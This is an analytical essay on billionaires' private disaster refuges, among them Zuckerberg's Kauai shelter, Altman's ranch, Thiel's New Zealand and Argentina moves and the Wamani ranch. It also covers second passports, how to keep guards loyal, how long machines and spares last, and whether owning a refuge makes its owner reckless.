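A gated estate depends on the police, power stations and supermarkets outside its walls. A private refuge is supposed to keep its owner alive after those have stopped working, so refuges are the main test of whether elites could survive a collapse. Newspapers have described many refuges, but often mix up what someone has built, what someone has only talked about building and what other people suspect.

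Nobody knows how many rich people have a refuge. The usual figure comes from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who told the New Yorker that over half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some "apocalypse insurance", such as an underground bunker (domain-b, *Silicon Valley elite preparing for apocalypse*, 2017). This was one person's guess about his peers, and the definition was loose. *THE BUNKER CLASS* (Stacy, 2026) notes that Hoffman compared the decision to buying a holiday home, so a well-stocked holiday home might count.

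### What owners have built, and the reasons they give

Mark Zuckerberg's shelter in Hawaii is the best-documented private refuge. In December 2023, Wired reported that his estate on the island of Kauai would include an underground space of about 5,000 square feet. Zuckerberg told Bloomberg that it was "just like a little shelter" and "like a basement" when asked whether it was a doomsday bunker (Fortune, 2024). The property is now worth about $300 million, and he owns more than 2,300 acres on the island. The shelter reportedly has its own energy source (Fortune, 2026).

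The shelter exists, but its purpose is uncertain. Hurricane Iniki wrecked much of Kauai in 1992, so an owner could want a strong basement with its own electricity without expecting society to collapse. The price is also weak evidence that the owner fears collapse. Most of the money went on land and houses, and $300 million is the same share of a $200 billion fortune as $750 is of a $500,000 one.

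Sam Altman has been more open. In 2016, before OpenAI was well known, he told the New Yorker that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur, California, that he could fly to. SFist (2016) quotes him as fearing a lethal synthetic virus, AI that attacks people and nuclear war over scarce resources. His backup plan for a pandemic was to fly to Peter Thiel's house in New Zealand. According to Antipov (2026), in *Конец света по подписке*, he told Vanity Fair ten years later that his ranch could run without outside utilities, but denied having a bunker with weapons on the walls. He cited Covid as one reason for his caution.

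Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, became a New Zealand citizen in 2011 and later bought land near Lake Wānaka. In 2022, the Guardian reported that the local council had refused him permission to build a lodge partly hidden in a hillside. The plans were for guest accommodation, though people often call it a bunker, and the dispute was mainly about the landscape. In 2026 he bought a mansion in Buenos Aires and moved there with his family for two months.

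Most explanations for that move come from people other than Thiel. The New York Times suggested that he might see Argentina as a refuge from runaway AI. Futrelle replies in *What's Really Behind Peter Thiel's Panicked Move to Argentina* that neither AI nor nuclear war would spare Buenos Aires, and thinks Thiel fears a political backlash against billionaires. This is also speculation, but a mansion in a huge city makes more sense as protection against hostile American politicians than against the collapse of society.

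The Wamani ranch, at the foot of the Andes in Mendoza, Argentina, is closer to a true refuge. The entrepreneur Martín Varsavsky and his partners bought its 32,000 hectares in December 2023. They have spent nearly $10 million on it and put up prefabricated houses, geodesic domes and a runway, according to an August 2026 Financial Times report summarised in Codreanu's *FT: Tech Billionaires Build Argentina Retreat for Nuclear War*. The owners are installing solar panels, plan to raise livestock and may load AI models onto local computers in case the world's servers fail.

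Varsavsky told the Financial Times that the Third World War had already begun and that "it makes sense to have a refuge". He later told local media that Wamani was a farm like any other and had no bunker, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Wamani* (2026). People close to one partner, Argentina's ambassador to the United States, say his investment has nothing to do with geopolitics. Both of Varsavsky's accounts could be partly true, since the owners take holidays at the ranch and are thinking of renting it out. He also has a commercial reason to stress the danger when talking to foreign investors and to play it down with neighbours who are short of water.

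### Passports and private jurisdictions

A second passport is a cheaper precaution. Argentina created an agency in July 2025 to offer citizenship to foreign investors who don't live there. The reported price is a donation of about $500,000 or the purchase of $1 million in government bonds. The scheme had not opened by mid-July 2026, according to *The global rich like Peter Thiel are eyeing the exit door* (Osmonbekov, 2026). One adviser tells clients to treat a second citizenship like fire insurance, as protection against risks such as a hurricane, political violence or a punitive new tax. A second citizenship alone wouldn't lower an American's tax bill, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live.

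Citizenship can matter a great deal in an emergency. When New Zealand closed its borders to most foreigners in March 2020, even those who owned houses there could not count on getting in. But a passport is useful only if a working government honours it, so someone who relies on a second passport still depends on a society, though a different one.

Self-governing zones rely on governments too. Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, has its own taxes, business rules and arbitrators, but Honduran criminal law still applies. Its founder, Erick Brimen, says he wants to reduce poverty by attracting investment. Its backers include a fund supported by Thiel. Honduras repealed the law behind such zones in 2022, and that December the company behind Próspera filed a claim for nearly $11 billion under a trade treaty. The country's supreme court ruled the zones unconstitutional in 2024. A treaty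 claim is a serious defence against a hostile government but would be worthless after a collapse, when there might be no tribunal to hear it and no state to pay.

Starbase, the Texas town around SpaceX's launch site, became a city in May 2025 after its residents voted 212 to 6 in favour. SpaceX provides much of its infrastructure. As Antipov points out, there is no evidence that Elon Musk created the city to survive a catastrophe.

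### Who is afraid of AI, and who is afraid of the poor

The people most explicit about preparing for an AI disaster are mostly not billionaires. Huxiu's *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026) reprints a Business Insider article about an AI safety researcher, called Henry (a pseudonym), who thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would threaten humanity within a few years. He was spending less than $10,000 on a shelter against engineered germs, made from a tent and air filters and stocked with three years of food. An entrepreneur sells a ready-made version for $39,000.

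Larger plans for an AI disaster have mostly remained talk. The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that some Anthropic employees have been scouting remote land for private refuges. Vesti.az's *В Anthropic обсуждали убежище на случай ИИ-катастрофы* (2026), also citing the Journal, reports only that in the company's early days staff discussed buying land but did not complete a purchase. Foundations linked to the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX discussed buying the Pacific island nation of Nauru but never did. The island was to be used for shelters in case a disaster killed between 50% and 99.99% of humanity.

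Fear of the poor is older and better documented than these plans. Evan Osnos, whose New Yorker article quoted Hoffman, described his interviews in Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*. Many executives worried less about any particular disaster than about the breakdown of order afterwards. Some expected AI to put people out of work and turn them against those who built it. Max Levchin, another PayPal co-founder and a critic of these preparations, said his peers were afraid of "the pitchforks".

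This fear connects refuges to the abandonment version of the scenario, because elites who fear a revolt have a selfish reason to keep other people fed, and a refuge they trusted would weaken that reason. But several of Osnos's subjects were worried about political disorder in general, which doesn't suggest a plan to abandon the poor. One former Facebook manager bought five acres on an island because the 2016 election had become so bitter, and a friend of another entrepreneur wanted a home abroad in case Donald Trump became a dictator.

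### How to keep the guards loyal

The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff writes in *Survival of the Richest* (2022) that he expected to give a talk about the future of technology, but instead met five rich men who wanted advice on surviving a disaster, according to RTÉ. They asked whether New Zealand or Alaska would be safer. *Why Billionaires Are Obsessed With the Apocalypse* (Pollen, 2024) recounts that they also asked how to keep armed guards loyal after what they called "the Event", and whether to withhold food or make the guards wear disciplinary collars. Rushkoff doesn't name the men, so nobody else can check the story, but the problem they raised is real.

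Guards obey an employer today because he pays them, because other employers would shun a guard who robbed a client, and because the police would arrest that guard. A collapse could remove all three reasons. Suppose a family of five and their twelve guards share a refuge with enough food to last them all three years. If the guards drove the family out, the same food would last the guards four years and three months.

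An owner could keep the food behind a lock that only he can open, but twelve armed men could probably force him to open it. A collar would be worse, since nobody would willingly put one on and every guard would look for a way to take it off. Rushkoff himself suggested treating the guards as friends now, so that they would have reasons to be loyal later. This is sensible and resembles Acemoglu and Wolitzky's argument about managers who live among their workers. But guards treated as friends would want to bring their own families, and a refuge for 17 people might have to hold 60.

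In an earlier essay about the meeting, Rushkoff wrote that the men had also considered robot guards. Unlike human guards, robots have no families to shelter and no reason to take the best rooms. If they worked reliably for years without human help, they would solve most of the problem of keeping guards loyal, just as automated forces could free a ruler from relying on soldiers' loyalty.

Until then, robots would mostly shift the problem from guards to the people who repair the robots. An owner who replaced twelve guards with machines and two technicians would have fewer people to fear, but either technician could disable the whole defence, whereas a rogue guard would have had to fight the other eleven. The owner could learn to do the repairs himself, but he would still need parts and would eventually be too old to do the work. If the robots obeyed only him, his heirs might fight over the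 password, or an intruder might take control of the robots by capturing him.

Owners with loyal guards would still have to give orders that many people couldn't bear to give. J.C. Cole, who runs a farming project meant to survive a collapse, told Rushkoff that armed gangs worried him less than "the woman at the end of the driveway holding a baby". Most owners would probably feed her if they had to look at her, but an owner who had set a machine in advance to turn everyone away might never learn that she had come.

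### Surviving for months

A good refuge could keep people alive through a short emergency. In a pandemic, a household with filtered air and a year's food could wait for a vaccine. After a nuclear attack, staying underground would protect people from the worst of the fallout, whose radiation falls by about 99% in the first two days.

Storing food is fairly easy. A person can live on roughly 220 kilograms of dry food a year. The Survival Condo, a luxury shelter in an old missile silo in Kansas, can support 75 people, who would need about 80 tonnes for five years. That would fit in a few shipping containers. The developer, Larry Hall, spent about $20 million on the shelter and sold full-floor apartments for around $3 million. He told Osnos that it could operate indefinitely with fish tanks, indoor vegetables and wind power.

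"Indefinitely" is hard to believe, mainly because machines break. Suppose a refuge relies on ten machines, such as a water pump, an air filter and a power inverter, and each has a 5% chance a year of failing beyond repair. Without spares, there is a 60% chance that all ten will last a year, but less than a 1% chance that they will last ten. This is how keeping spares would change the odds:

| Spares for each machine | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 50 years |
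|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| One | 41% | Almost zero |
| Five | Over 99% | 68% |

These failure rates are invented, but they show that a rich owner could stay safe for decades by filling a warehouse with spares. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that spares don't age. Batteries, rubber seals and many medicines deteriorate in storage. Unopened insulin, for example, usually has a shelf life of two or three years even when refrigerated. A person with type 1 diabetes could therefore outlive the collapse of society by a few years at most, unless somebody in the refuge could make insulin.

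An offline AI model, like the one planned for Wamani, could explain how to diagnose appendicitis or rewind a motor. But someone would still have to remove the appendix, with sterile instruments and an anaesthetic, and a group of 75 might include one surgeon or none.

A more self-sufficient refuge is harder to defend because its farms and springs take up space. If the Wamani ranch were a square, its boundary would be about 72 kilometres long. Posting a guard every 500 metres, in three shifts, would require around 430 people, who would all need food. Drones could watch the boundary with far fewer people. The owners could defend only the houses, but thirsty neighbours would want the four springs. Secrecy won't help much, since newspapers have published the ranch's location.

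### Keeping a society going

Most research on refuges from global catastrophes is about the survival of humanity rather than of wealthy individuals. Nick Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, asked when a purpose-built refuge would make the difference between recovery and extinction. The disaster would have to kill nearly everyone outside, spare the people inside, and leave a world they could live in afterwards. Beckstead thought few of the proposed disasters fit this description. He also pointed out that submarines, government bunkers and isolated peoples already provide some of the same protection.

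A bunker that adds nothing to humanity's chances of survival could still save its owner's life if a disaster killed most people but left millions of survivors elsewhere. The owner would then depend on those survivors for new pumps and insulin.

Studies of islands suggest the same thing. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2020) ranked island nations as refuges from an extreme pandemic and put Australia, New Zealand and Iceland at the top. Their later study of nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, again favoured Australia and New Zealand, which normally produce far more food than their people eat. Argentina also has a large food surplus, so Varsavsky's choice of country is more reasonable than Futrelle's criticism implies. However, these findings are about whole countries with farms, ports, hospitals and millions of people, and they don't carry over to a private estate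 in one of them. Even New Zealand imports its refined fuel and most of its medicines.

Small isolated groups may also lose skills. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) argued that Tasmanians stopped making bone tools and catching fish after rising seas cut them off from Australia, because a population of a few thousand produced too few experts for others to copy. Other anthropologists dispute this and think the Tasmanians may have had good reasons to change how they lived. If Henrich is even partly right, a few dozen people would struggle to preserve modern medicine or electronics for more than a generation. Stored books and AI models might slow the loss.

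Varsavsky seems to understand this. He hopes that a functioning society would survive in southern South America after a war in the north, so that Wamani would be a remote house in a country that still worked. This is a reasonable plan for the escape version of the scenario, where the disaster happens somewhere else, but it would fail in the abandonment version if the surrounding society collapsed. The owners would then need something like Carvalho's club of families that supply each other. Nobody has built anything like that, and Wamani's owners have not yet bought the land to grow their own crops.

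### Whether refuges make their owners reckless

A common complaint is that people who can escape a disaster will do less to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard, and a small model shows how it would work. Suppose an executive can gain $B$ from a risky project, which has a chance $p$ of causing a disaster that would cost the executive $L$. A refuge would prevent a fraction $r$ of that loss. A purely selfish executive goes ahead if:

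$$B > p(1-r)L$$

If $B$ is 5% of $L$, the executive accepts up to a 5% risk without a refuge. A refuge that prevents half the loss raises this limit to 10%, and one that prevents 90% raises it to 50%. The formula leaves out everyone else's losses. The risk executives accept depends on how well they think the refuge would protect them, so a useless bunker could do harm if its owner trusted it. The delay before elites suffer in the HANDY model could have a similar effect.

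The most quoted evidence is a remark by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," he reportedly told colleagues. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025) quotes the remark from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, whose source was a researcher who was there. According to Huxiu's *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* (2026), Sutskever was speaking at a meeting with new researchers in the summer of 2023 and added that entering the bunker would be optional.

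Sutskever's remark about a bunker is weak evidence of recklessness. By Hao's account, he thought governments would want AGI so badly that the core scientists would need protection, which is different from planning to sit out the end of the world. There is no sign that OpenAI built the bunker. Later that year, Sutskever also tried to remove Altman as chief executive, and he then founded the company Safe Superintelligence. None of this proves that he was careful, but the idea of a bunker doesn't seem to have made him relaxed about the danger.

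Huxiu's article argues more broadly that AI leaders with refuges ask everyone else to bear the risk. Its main example is Altman, who said in October 2026 that society must tolerate some "bad things", such as hacking and scams, to get the benefits of AI. An off-grid ranch offers little protection from a scam, so owning one probably didn't change his opinion. As for larger disasters, he told the Wall Street Journal in 2023 that none of his preparations would help if AGI went wrong. If he meant it, his $r$ for that kind of disaster is close to zero, and the ranch gives him no extra reason to gamble.

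No study seems to have tested whether owning a refuge changes how executives treat other people's safety. Comparing people with and without refuges would be difficult, because anyone who thinks a disaster is likely has a reason both to prepare for it and to try to prevent it. Henry, for example, has his tent and air filters, but he also works on AI safety and gives a third of his income to organisations in that field. Research on other kinds of protection is mixed. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers in safer cars took more risks, which cancelled out the benefit. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that American seat belt laws saved lives, and found no significant sign that drivers became more careless.

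Levchin complained to Osnos about neglect more than recklessness. When people tell him their plans for the apocalypse, he asks how much they have given to their local homeless shelter. Building a refuge is unlikely to leave them unable to give, since even Zuckerberg's estate cost a tiny part of his fortune. The greater loss would be political, if people with the influence to strengthen a hospital system or slow down a dangerous project decided they no longer needed to try.
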